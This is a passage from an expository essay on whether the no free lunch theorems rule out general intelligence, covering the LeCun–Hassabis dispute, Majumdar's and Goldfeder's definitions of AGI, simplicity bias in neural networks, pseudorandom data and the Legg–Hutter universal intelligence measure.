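People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*, for general intelligence. But the tests include only tasks that people can do, since a test that everyone fails would be useless, so *g* doesn't show that human intelligence extends to other kinds of task. Chollet compares *g* with physical fitness. Results in sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws would also be correlated and yield a general factor of fitness, but nobody would infer that a very fit person could cope on the surface of Venus. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest, yet they are unfit for almost all of the universe by volume. Chollet thinks human minds have a similarly broad but limited range.

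The evidence for this view is psychological. People quickly find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. Chollet attributes this to inborn assumptions, such as that objects persist when out of sight and that other creatures pursue goals. These assumptions are an inductive bias in the sense of the theorems. They let people learn some things very fast but help little with tasks they do not fit.

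*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a more drastic example from the neural network researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and inserted a device that reconnected the fibers in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same signals as before, only shuffled, and LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. This seems plausible, but some other learner could master the task. Neighboring fibers usually carry similar signals, so a program could recover most of the original layout by checking which fibers tend to be active together. The visual cortex would do badly because it relies on fibers that arrive side by side carrying signals from neighboring parts of the eye.

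Yampolskiy goes further and calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. People fail this test, because programs can already estimate someone's age from a photograph of the retina and work out passwords from the sound of typing. By Putnam's argument, though, every machine fails it too. Yampolskiy also suggests that an AI which contained many algorithms and chose among them would escape the no free lunch theorems. But choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, as Edmonds and Gershenson point out, so the theorems would still apply.

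The human cases do not depend on the theorems. They show empirically that people are specialized even among tasks that exist in this universe, and this could have turned out otherwise. This finding also puts no limit on machines. Chollet says there is no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and that systems could exceed it within the human range of tasks or cover a wider range. Chollet rejects a single absolute scale such as Legg and Hutter's, and would instead measure how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills over a stated scope of tasks. Chollet regards human tasks as the only scope that researchers can assess at present.

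### Majumdar's definition and the fragility claim

In January 2026 Majumdar wrote this dependence into the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). An agent has AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and a budget of resources. Given these four items, the agent must meet nine conditions, such as learning a new task within a limited number of attempts, benefiting from earlier tasks, and correctly judging how likely it is to succeed. The simplest condition, breadth, requires the agent to reach a pass mark on all but a small share of the tasks, say 0.6 on at least 95% of them. By this definition, both "this system has AGI" and a forecast of the year AGI will arrive are incomplete without the four items, just as "Anna is taller" is incomplete without saying who she is taller than.

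The theorem behind this view takes two lines to prove. Any agent with uneven performance does some task well and another badly, so it passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if all the weight is on the second. The proof does not use the no free lunch theorems. It relies on distributions that contain a single task, which nobody would propose as a test of general intelligence, so it leaves open whether an agent could pass under one sensible distribution and fail under another.

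Majumdar instead uses the no free lunch theorems against defining AGI as the capacity to learn any task from data. The related definition, a system that can solve any problem, fails for another reason: "any problem" includes the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. One can exclude such problems, but then the definition depends entirely on which problems are excluded.

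Majumdar's boldest claim is that generality is fragile. A cliff set is a set of tasks that the agent fails and that a slight change in the distribution could give weight to. Majumdar measures the size of a change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the weights that the old and new distributions give to any one set of tasks. If 3% of the weight moves from board games to card games, the distance is 0.03. Majumdar then scales down all task weights by a fraction η and adds the weight η to one task that the agent fails. If η is larger than the permitted share of failures, the agent no longer meets the breadth condition.

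Majumdar concludes from this that arbitrarily small shifts can destroy generality, but that doesn't follow, because the proof requires η to exceed the permitted failure rate. If an agent may fail 5% of tasks, the proof needs a shift of more than 5%. An agent that fails 4.9% of tasks stops passing once slightly more than 0.1% of the weight moves onto tasks it fails, but one that fails only 1% still passes after any shift of up to 4%. Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar gap, because it counts any positive share of tasks with a large drop in performance as a violation, even though the definition permits a small share.

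An average score, by contrast, changes only slightly when the distribution over tasks changes slightly. Suppose performance lies between 0 and 1 and two distributions are a distance t apart. Moving from one to the other shifts a total weight of t from some tasks to others. At worst, the agent scores 1 on the tasks that lose weight and 0 on those that gain it, so its average changes by at most t.

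A shift of size t can change the gap between two agents' scores by at most 2t, since one may lose up to t while the other gains up to t. With a weight of 0.9 on board games, A leads B by 0.82 to 0.60, so A stays ahead after any shift smaller than 0.11, even if the shift adds new games at which A is useless and B is perfect. If weight moves only from board games to ball games, A stays ahead until the shift reaches 0.275.

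If no agent's average changes by more than t, the ceiling, which is the highest average, doesn't either, and the headroom changes by at most 2t. People who disagree slightly about the weights will therefore agree closely about the ceiling and about any clear ranking. The bound doesn't help when they disagree a lot. For example, two distributions with no tasks in common are at a distance of 1, which allows a score to change from 0 to 1.

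### Which definitions the theorems rule out

LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026). Goldfeder and colleagues identify two reasons why people regard human intelligence as general: an educated adult can do many kinds of things, from planning to climbing stairs, and people can specialize in whatever they choose, from medicine to plumbing. They object that both reasons are circular, because they measure human ability against a list of things that humans do.

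The paper then applies three tests to existing definitions of general intelligence, which all fail. A definition must describe something feasible, be consistent (anything it calls general must really be general), and allow people to measure progress. The definitions come from Legg and Hutter, Chollet, OpenAI, two research groups led by Hendrycks and Morris, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

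| Proposed by | Definition in brief | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis | Can do nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Inconsistent | Restricted to humans and to cognitive tasks |
| Chollet | Acquires skills efficiently over a scope of tasks | Inconsistent | General only "in a limited sense" |
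| Morris and colleagues | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent | Covers only some tasks |
| OpenAI | The same wording | Not assessable | The list of tasks keeps growing |
| Morris and colleagues | Performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Infeasible | Finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Infeasible | Finite resources, with all computable environments in scope |

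One wording appears twice with different verdicts. The verdicts may be compatible, because the paper lists only one failing per definition and notes that some definitions have several.

Only the two verdicts of "infeasible" relate to the no free lunch theorems. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Wolpert and Macready for the claim that no single algorithm works best on every problem, and infer that a definition covering everything computable is impossible to satisfy. But neither definition requires an algorithm that works best on every problem. Morris and colleagues require a wide range of tasks, and the theorems allow an agent to do well on a wide range if it does badly elsewhere. Legg and Hutter's definition does cover all computable environments, but it is a scale with no pass mark, and a dog, for example, has a score on it. The scale can rank two agents even if no agent excels in every environment,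 and because it weights environments unequally, the theorems do not force the two scores to be equal. The paper also argues that finite energy spread over endless tasks leaves almost none for each, but that argument is about limited resources and does not depend on the theorems' averages over all problems.

The four verdicts of "inconsistent" depend on what "general" means. If it means "covering everything", then a definition limited to human tasks or paid work is misnamed. Many people use the word more loosely, as in "general hospital", and for them there is no inconsistency. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field. They argue that the belief that human intelligence is general has led researchers to aim too low, at imitating people. That is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but it gives no reason to think that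 a system meeting one of these definitions could not exist.

The paper's own proposal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. It would be measured by how fast it learns new skills. But a single measure of speed across skills needs weights, just as a single measure of performance does. Suppose one system learns to predict protein structures in a day and to fold laundry in a year, while for another the times are reversed. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much each skill counts. The paper doesn't specify what makes a task useful, so it also leaves the choice of weights open.

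### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had objected to the term AGI for some time. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialized. The public argument began with The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a December 15 podcast episode in which he dismissed the idea that larger language models will lead to superintelligence.

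The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported LeCun's argument that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized and its apparent generality is an illusion. His example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because playing well requires exploring a branching tree of possible moves, and the brain is too slow and has too little memory for that. LeCun added that computers had mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still couldn't do what any cat can, so what people find intellectually hard is a poor guide to what is hard in itself.

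Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted part of the no free lunch argument, namely that any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree around the distribution it is learning. But he argued that a system is general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, like a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. He considered human brains and large AI models to be approximately such machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Magnus Carlsen might not play chess perfectly, he said, but Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move.

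Elon Musk posted "Demis is right", Benzinga reported in *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer in their February paper, accepting the distinction between universal and general intelligence but denying that people have either. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean adapting to any computable task with enough time and resources. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, this would miss the point, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny sliver of the possible problems. They also use the chess example to argue that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards. Many people regard him as the best player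 ever, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

Chess is weak evidence about generality, though. Carlsen's defeats show that the best human plays chess well below the level machines achieve. But people can learn chess, and some become very good by human standards, so the defeats don't show that it is outside the range of tasks humans can learn. Hassabis's reply that people invented the game is about that range and doesn't address how well they play. The comparison also assumes that one can rank humans and programs on a single scale, at least for one game.

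### Three claims about generality

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for three different claims. The first is that an agent could be optimal on everything. Nobody in the exchange asserts this, and Legg and Hutter's game with the twenty $10 notes refutes it.

Hassabis makes a different claim, that a system with unlimited resources could learn anything computable. The no free lunch theorems for learners do not contradict this, because they concern points the learner has not seen, and unlimited data about a finite collection of points would leave none unseen. Taken literally, however, the claim is too strong. A universal machine can *run* every program, but Putnam's construction shows that no learning program can *learn* every computable sequence from examples, even with unlimited time.

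A weaker version of the claim is true. A single learner can predict every sequence that some program can produce at a rate of at least one bit per billion steps, with only finitely many mistakes on each. The learner goes through the possible programs in order, discards any that are too slow or contradict the data, and predicts with the first one left.

Even when unlimited time makes learning possible, a learner may have no way to determine when it has finished. Edmonds and Gershenson give the example of learning which of the first n programs, in a numbered list of all programs, eventually halt on each of the first n inputs. A learner can start with a table of zeros, run each program on each input for longer and longer, and change an entry to 1 when the program halts. The table eventually becomes correct, but no general method can determine when, since such a method would solve the halting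 problem.

Ability with unlimited resources is not useful for ranking agents. A beginner with unlimited time and paper could play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation. By that measure, LeCun's objection to human chess would no longer apply, but the beginner would rank equal to Carlsen.

The remaining claim, and the one with practical consequences, is that an agent could be good at most of the tasks that actually arise. Whether it is true depends entirely on which tasks arise and how often. Goldfeder and colleagues argue against human generality by counting, and their count is correct. With 300 yes-or-no inputs there are 2³⁰⁰ possible input patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that could represent every yes-or-no rule on these patterns would need one bit of memory per pattern, which is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. But this limit applies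 to any computer as well as to brains, and nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. A tiny share of all possible problems could still include most of the problems people care about.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on an internet forum, points out that people with computers and people in organizations come closer to generality than individuals do, but still have blind spots of their own. The post raises the possibility that extending intelligence to new domains is very hard. That would be a fact about the world, which the no free lunch theorems could not establish.

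Hassabis and LeCun are closer on this last claim than they sound. Hassabis concedes that a finite system has to specialize around some distribution. LeCun and his co-authors grant in the February paper that people can quickly learn an impressive range of things. Hassabis and LeCun disagree about how much of what matters lies within that range.

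## The view that real environments are too structured for the uniform average to matter

A common reply to the no free lunch theorems is that almost all the worlds in a uniform average lack patterns, while ours has them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) call the theorems' assumptions "completely misaligned with the real world" in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Their example is a sequence of a million 1s. Under the uniform average, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, yet nobody would bet on 0 at even odds.

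There is strong evidence that real environments contain patterns, but the view depends just as much on whether learners can find them, which is a harder question.

### Almost all possible labelings are patternless

Suppose a data set has n items, each with a yes or no label. The labels form a string x of n bits, and K(x) is its Kolmogorov complexity. If every labeling is equally likely, then

P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1 − k)

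If n binary labels are drawn uniformly at random, the chance that a program at least k bits shorter than the labels can output them is below 2^(1 − k). There is one program of 0 bits, two of 1 bit, four of 2 bits and so on, so fewer than 2^(n − k + 1) programs have at most n − k bits. Each outputs at most one string, and dividing by the 2^n possible strings gives the bound. For 1,000 items, fewer than one labeling in 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) can be shortened by at least 100 bits.

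Goldblum and colleagues turn this count into a no free lunch theorem of their own, using the fact that a good classifier can compress labels. A label to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.9 takes only 0.15 bits to store, while one to which it gave 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. A file with the classifier's program and the stored labels is enough to recover the whole labeling. If the labels are random, there is almost certainly no file much shorter than the labels themselves, so the classifier must either predict badly or be very long. With C classes and a classifier p, the theorem states that

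average bits per label ≥ log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every classifier at once. The constant c depends on the programming language. For example, on a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier whose program is 10,000 bits long needs at least about 0.99 bits per label, compared with 1 for blind guessing, and it can't get more than roughly 56% of the labels right.

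Wolpert's theorem averages over labelings and measures error only on unseen points. This theorem holds for nearly every individual random labeling. It also covers the training data, because a classifier that memorizes labels has to contain them and is therefore long. It shows that no short classifier does well on labels that lack a short description, but it does not guarantee that a learner will succeed when a short description exists.

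### Physical reasons for expecting patterns

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) looked to physics for the source of the patterns. There are 256^1,000,000 possible grayscale images with a million pixels and 256 values per pixel. An arbitrary rule for how likely each image is to show a cat would need a separate probability for every one of them. Yet neural networks with a few million adjustable numbers (parameters) recognize cats quite well.

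Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the laws of nature can be specified with very few numbers. They describe a probability distribution with a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of observed quantities. In principle a term could multiply thousands of quantities, but in physics it typically multiplies two to four. Most terms also drop out because things directly affect only what is near them (locality), and the remaining terms share coefficients because the same law holds at different places and times (symmetry).

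Suppose a microphone records 1,000 successive air pressures. A formula in which each term multiplies at most two of these pressures has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighboring moments affect each other directly, about 2,000 remain. If the same rule also applies at every moment, 3 are enough.

Complicated things in nature also arise in simple steps. About ten cosmological numbers determine the statistics of the early universe, and a few more steps lead from those statistics to the 10^12 numbers that a satellite records. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) likewise names locality and compositionality (building complex things from simpler parts) as the two principles behind deep learning.

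Locality supplies the kind of neighbor structure that Igel and Toussaint argued can make some optimizers outperform others. But Lin and colleagues concede that a simple law doesn't guarantee simple data. The data will generally be messy if an observer misses some of the variables or sees them only in scrambled form. Their argument also concerns whether a small network can represent a function, not whether training will find that network.

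*Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) raises another possibility, that people see locality everywhere because brains have mostly local wiring and must use local methods. Ordinary human tasks have this structure whichever explanation is right, so the difference hardly matters for them. It matters more for machines that go far beyond people. If the brain-based explanation is right, tasks that people never took up might lack the structure that makes familiar ones learnable.

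Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that the useful structure is specific. They describe a study in which Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and found that the contrast in the pictures had the same statistics at every resolution. Neighboring pixels within an object have similar brightness, and brightness changes sharply at the edges. The usual training method tends to find smooth functions, which suit such data. The same networks can memorize images with random labels, but then they fail on new images, so the difference in how well they generalize must come from the data.

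Batterman and Woodward conclude that no ranking of hypotheses by simplicity can be right for every kind of data. When a preference for simple hypotheses works, it works because it encodes facts about the domain. Their test case is tables, such as a spreadsheet of customers, where the columns have no natural neighbors. They cite studies from 2022 in which neural networks did worse on tables than decision-tree methods.

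### Compressing real data

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data are compressible, starting with bzip2, a common file compression program. It reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes. If the text were random, the chance of it compressing this much would be below 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. The same data compressed only to 836.7 megabytes after being shuffled, so the savings don't just come from wasteful storage. The gap was proportionally smaller for a collection of recorded speech, which compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 when shuffled.

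Those tests concern the inputs, whereas the theorems for learners concern the labels. To test labels, Goldblum and colleagues trained small networks on various tables and on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then compressed each network and added up the size of its code, its parameters and the labels as encoded with its predictions. On most of the tables and on the photographs, the total was well below the size of a plain list of labels. They balanced the classes in the tables beforehand, so the savings there couldn't come just from one label being more common. The method can easily miss structure in small data sets, because the code alone takes about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits. A table with 10,000 yes-or-no labels would look incompressible however regular it was.

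Another experiment bears directly on Batterman and Woodward's claim. Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. Such networks are designed to detect patterns among neighboring pixels in photographs. They still predicted well here, although the arrangement of the pixels was arbitrary.

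Goldblum and colleagues explain this with a guarantee for classifiers that have short descriptions. If a classifier's description takes K bits and it was trained on n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a 1,000-bit classifier, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the last term is about 0.06. On the tables, the guaranteed error was close to the measured error. The networks had found short rules that fit the data, and this was nearly enough to explain their success.

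This experiment shows that a network can do much better than chance on data it wasn't designed for. It doesn't show that such a network is the best choice for tables, so it is compatible with the studies that Batterman and Woodward cite. However, Goldblum and colleagues mention later work in which a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, achieved the best results on small tables. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes that method as training on artificial examples from a designed prior, so somebody still supplied assumptions about the data.

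### Learners that favor simple functions

Structure in the data helps only if learners have a matching inductive bias. Goldblum and colleagues tested for one in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They generated number sequences from formulas that combine 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with complexity, and the largest version of the model gave simple sequences more probability than the small versions did.

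GPT-3 might have picked up this tendency from its training data, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested an untrained version of the older GPT-2, with random parameters. They had it generate strings of ten symbols and defined complexity as the length of the block that repeats, so that 0, 0, 0, ... has complexity 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has complexity 2. Simple strings were again exponentially more likely, and training made the tendency stronger. The untrained model could predict the next symbol of a simple string better than chance, although its average over all strings of ten bits was exactly 50%, as it must be under Wolpert's theorem. But repetition is a very limited kind of simplicity, and tending to repeat symbols is far from being able to discover rules.

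These models are now several generations old, and showing that networks have a bias doesn't show that the bias is why they succeed. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already found that networks with random parameters mostly compute simple functions, but it was hard to change that bias and test the effect. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do so, using a type of artificial neuron for which a wider spread of starting parameters weakens the bias.

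Mingard and colleagues trained networks to learn functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 combinations of inputs and about 3 × 10^38 such functions. They trained the networks on 64 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test set. The networks with a strong bias predicted simple functions well, and those with a weaker bias did much worse. All the networks did poorly on very complex functions.

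Even the weaker bias made each of the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. That still wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so there are about a billion times as many functions with 60 bits of complexity as with 30. If each function's probability halves with every extra bit, the two effects cancel and each level of complexity gets the same total probability. If it halves only with every second bit, the 60-bit functions are together about 33,000 times as probable as the 30-bit ones. The networks that learned well were close to the point where the effects cancel.

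In a preprint of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with real images. When they trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 photographs, errors increased as the bias weakened. When they gave a quarter or half of the digits wrong labels, the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank, as one would expect if the bias helps because the correct labels follow simple rules. But the calculations that worked for seven inputs were impossible for images. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases other than simplicity.

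A preference for simple rules can also mislead. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that hard problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a very simple rule that seems to work is probably a shortcut. For instance, a classifier might recognize cows by the grass behind them and fail when a cow stands on a beach. The guarantee for short classifiers doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

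### Training on the output of random programs

Researchers have also tested the reply by training networks on data unrelated to our world. If real data share their structure with the output of programs in general, such training should still help. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs for a universal machine. They hoped to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal but uncomputable method that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. The networks learned to predict some kinds of program output that weren't in their training data.

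In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training carries over to natural data. They used two networks, both initialized with random parameters. The generator wrote programs, a computer ran them, and the learner predicted the output one byte at a time. The generator was rewarded for programs whose output extended what the learner had recently been able to learn. Cowsik and colleagues had first considered rewarding it for output that was hard to predict, but any program can produce such output by adding random bytes.

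The learner never trained on natural data, although the researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Its predictions of text, images, speech and music still improved steadily with more computing. Except on DNA, the rate of improvement was comparable to that of networks trained directly on such data. But its error levels off at a higher point than theirs, because random programs contain no facts about our particular world. The experiments also used small networks, with fewer than 25 million parameters.

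This is stronger evidence for shared structure than the tests with GPT-3, because the learner couldn't have picked up its habits from human text. Other evidence for shared structure includes *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which searches for programs that generate useful training data and finds that they transfer between tasks.

A preference for short programs was not enough by itself. When Cowsik and colleagues trained a network on random programs from a fixed distribution that favored short ones, it improved far more slowly. In a sample of 164 million such programs, they found arithmetic sequences like 1, 3, 5, 7, but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The generator found all of these within 512 rounds, whereas random sampling would take more than 53,000. The useful programs were rare even among short programs, and they differed from the rest in that a learner could make progress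 on their output.

### Short programs that no efficient learner can predict

Cryptography supplies data that are highly compressible but, as far as anyone knows, unlearnable in practice. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Equivalently, no efficient method can predict the next bit of the string noticeably better than guessing. A test or method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

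Suppose a cryptographic generator stretches a 256-bit key into a string of a million bits. A program consisting of the generator and the key outputs the string, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits. By the counting bound, almost no random string of that length is so simple. An efficient learner will still get about half of the bits wrong.

A learner with unlimited computing time could predict the bits with at most 256 mistakes. It would keep a list of all 2^256 keys, predict each bit by majority vote of the keys still on the list, and cross off every key that turned out to be wrong. Each mistake would remove at least half of the remaining keys. But a computer that checked 10^18 keys a second would need more than 10^41 times the age of the universe to go through the list once.

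| A million bits from | Shortest program | Mistakes by an efficient learner | Mistakes with unlimited computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating 01 | Very short | A few | A few |
| A generator with a 256-bit key | At most a few thousand bits | About 500,000 | At most 256 |
| Coin tosses | About a million bits | About 500,000 | About 500,000 |

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that distinguishes these cases. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimizes its own length plus the expected length of the data when encoded with its predictions. The length of this program is the epiplexity S, which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy H, which measures what still looks random to that observer. For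 a generator G that turns a random k-bit key into n bits, they prove that an efficient observer faces

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε

Here c is a constant, and ε is the tiny advantage an efficient test may have in distinguishing the output from coin tosses. The string thus looks almost completely random and contains almost no learnable structure, although it was generated from only k random bits.

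The same problem arises for functions, which are closer to the setting of the no free lunch theorems. In the 1980s Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function from a generator that doubles the length of its key. The first input bit selects the left or right half of the generator's output, that half becomes the new key, and the process repeats for each remaining bit. With 100-bit inputs, a short key determines 2^100 answers, and anyone who has the key can compute any one of them in 100 steps. An efficient learner without the key can't predict the remaining answers, even after seeing the answers for inputs it chose.

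Kearns and Valiant extended such limits to much simpler kinds of function. Under standard assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, no efficient learner can learn every function that a small network with only a few layers of on-off units can compute. This leaves a gap in the physical argument, because Lin and colleagues show that small networks can represent many functions that occur in nature, but a function can have a small network that no efficient training method will find.

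All of this rests on the conjecture that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for instance, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Finzi and colleagues point out that the order in which a learner sees data can therefore matter. Predicting the primes after seeing their product is harder than predicting the product after seeing the primes.

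Finzi and colleagues also looked for such differences outside cryptography. They trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Each cell's new color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors, so eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. The models were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. They soon predicted rule 15 perfectly, improved slowly on rule 54 as computing increased, and made no progress on rule 30. The three rules are equally local and equally short, so neither property explains the difference.

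Rule 30 is a weaker example than the pseudorandom generator, because a learner that knew it was looking at a cellular automaton could try all 256 rules on a few examples and find the right one almost immediately. The models failed because of how they learn and how much computing they can do per answer. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer spends a bounded amount of computation on each input, which prevents it from carrying out many short algorithms.

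How much this matters depends on how often unpredictable data occur. Encrypted messages are common, but people designed them to be unpredictable, and hardly anyone would count failure to predict them as a lack of intelligence. In nature, total unpredictability seems less common than a mix of predictable and unpredictable features. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until nobody can predict the exact state, but an observer can still learn how often each kind of state occurs.

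### Environments that adapt to the learner

Structure also gives little protection against an environment that reacts to the learner's predictions. The sequence in Putnam's argument is an extreme case. The program that generates it runs the learner and reverses each prediction, so it is only slightly longer than the learner's own program and takes hardly any more time. A short, fast learner can therefore be defeated by an environment that is highly compressible and quick to compute, and that contains no cryptographic secret.

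Goldblum and colleagues respond to worst-case theorems by arguing that a learner's catastrophic failures don't matter if they never come up in practice. That is reasonable when the environment doesn't respond to the learner, as with planets or rocks. But an opponent looks for the cases where the learner fails. A spammer can try different wordings until one gets past the filter, and may need only a few attempts. The email still follows the rules of English, so the data remain structured, but the filter's rule for identifying spam stops working.

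Randomness offers some defense. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who follows a predictable rule can lose every round to an opponent who knows the rule, but a player who tosses the coin wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. Nobody can do better than that against a perfect opponent, so more intelligence brings no further gain. If the opponent can use only efficient methods, a pseudorandom generator with a secret key works just as well as real coin tosses.

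### What kind of structure the reply needs

The reply holds even if patternless environments are common. Suppose that 20% of the weight is on structured environments and 80% is spread evenly over all yes-or-no functions. On unseen points, every learner averages 0.5 across these functions, so this part adds 0.4 to everyone's score. That can't change the ranking, but it does reduce the differences. If the best possible agent scores 0.95 on the structured environments and people score 0.75, the headroom there is 0.20. Over the whole mixture, the ceiling is 0.59, the human score is 0.55, and the headroom is only 0.04.

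Pseudorandom environments affect the scores of efficient agents in almost the same way, because these agents all do about as well as chance. But an agent with unlimited computing time would score close to 1 in them. With 30% of the weight on such environments, it would score about 0.15 higher overall than any agent someone could build. The highest logically possible score can therefore be much higher than the highest achievable in practice, even when every environment has a short program.

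For learning to work in practice, then, it isn't enough that environments are compressible. An efficient method must be able to find the patterns from a realistic amount of data, and the patterns must persist when the learner starts to act on them. The success of neural networks on images, text and many scientific problems indicates that a good deal of the world is like this. (Whether past success justifies expecting the same of new environments is Hume's question again.)

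A single ranking of learners also requires the same learner to do best on the different kinds of structure. In experiments by Cowsik and colleagues, a network trained on the output of random artificial grammars was better at predicting text and computer code, while the one trained on the generator's programs was better at images, music and speech. Both groups of data are full of learnable patterns, but which network scores higher overall still depends on how much weight each group gets.

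## The view that weighting environments by simplicity gives one ranking and one ceiling

When one learner is better at text and another at music, ranking them requires deciding how much text and music count. Legg and Hutter proposed weighting every computable environment by simplicity, so that environments described by shorter programs get more weight. Their measure places all agents on a single scale, and an idealized agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. But the length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it, and the choice of machine matters much more for agents that act than for learners that only predict.

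### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in it. An environment is computable if a program can work out the probability of each observation and reward. It can therefore involve chance. No program can predict a coin toss, but a program can easily state that heads has a probability of 1/2. Legg and Hutter also require that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1, which keeps every score finite.

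Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The total weight can't exceed 1 because the machine uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular K-bit program is 2^(−K), and these chances can't add up to more than 1. The weights add up to less than 1, but dividing them all by their sum would rescale every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

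Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They think a test should, on average, reward agents that apply this principle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

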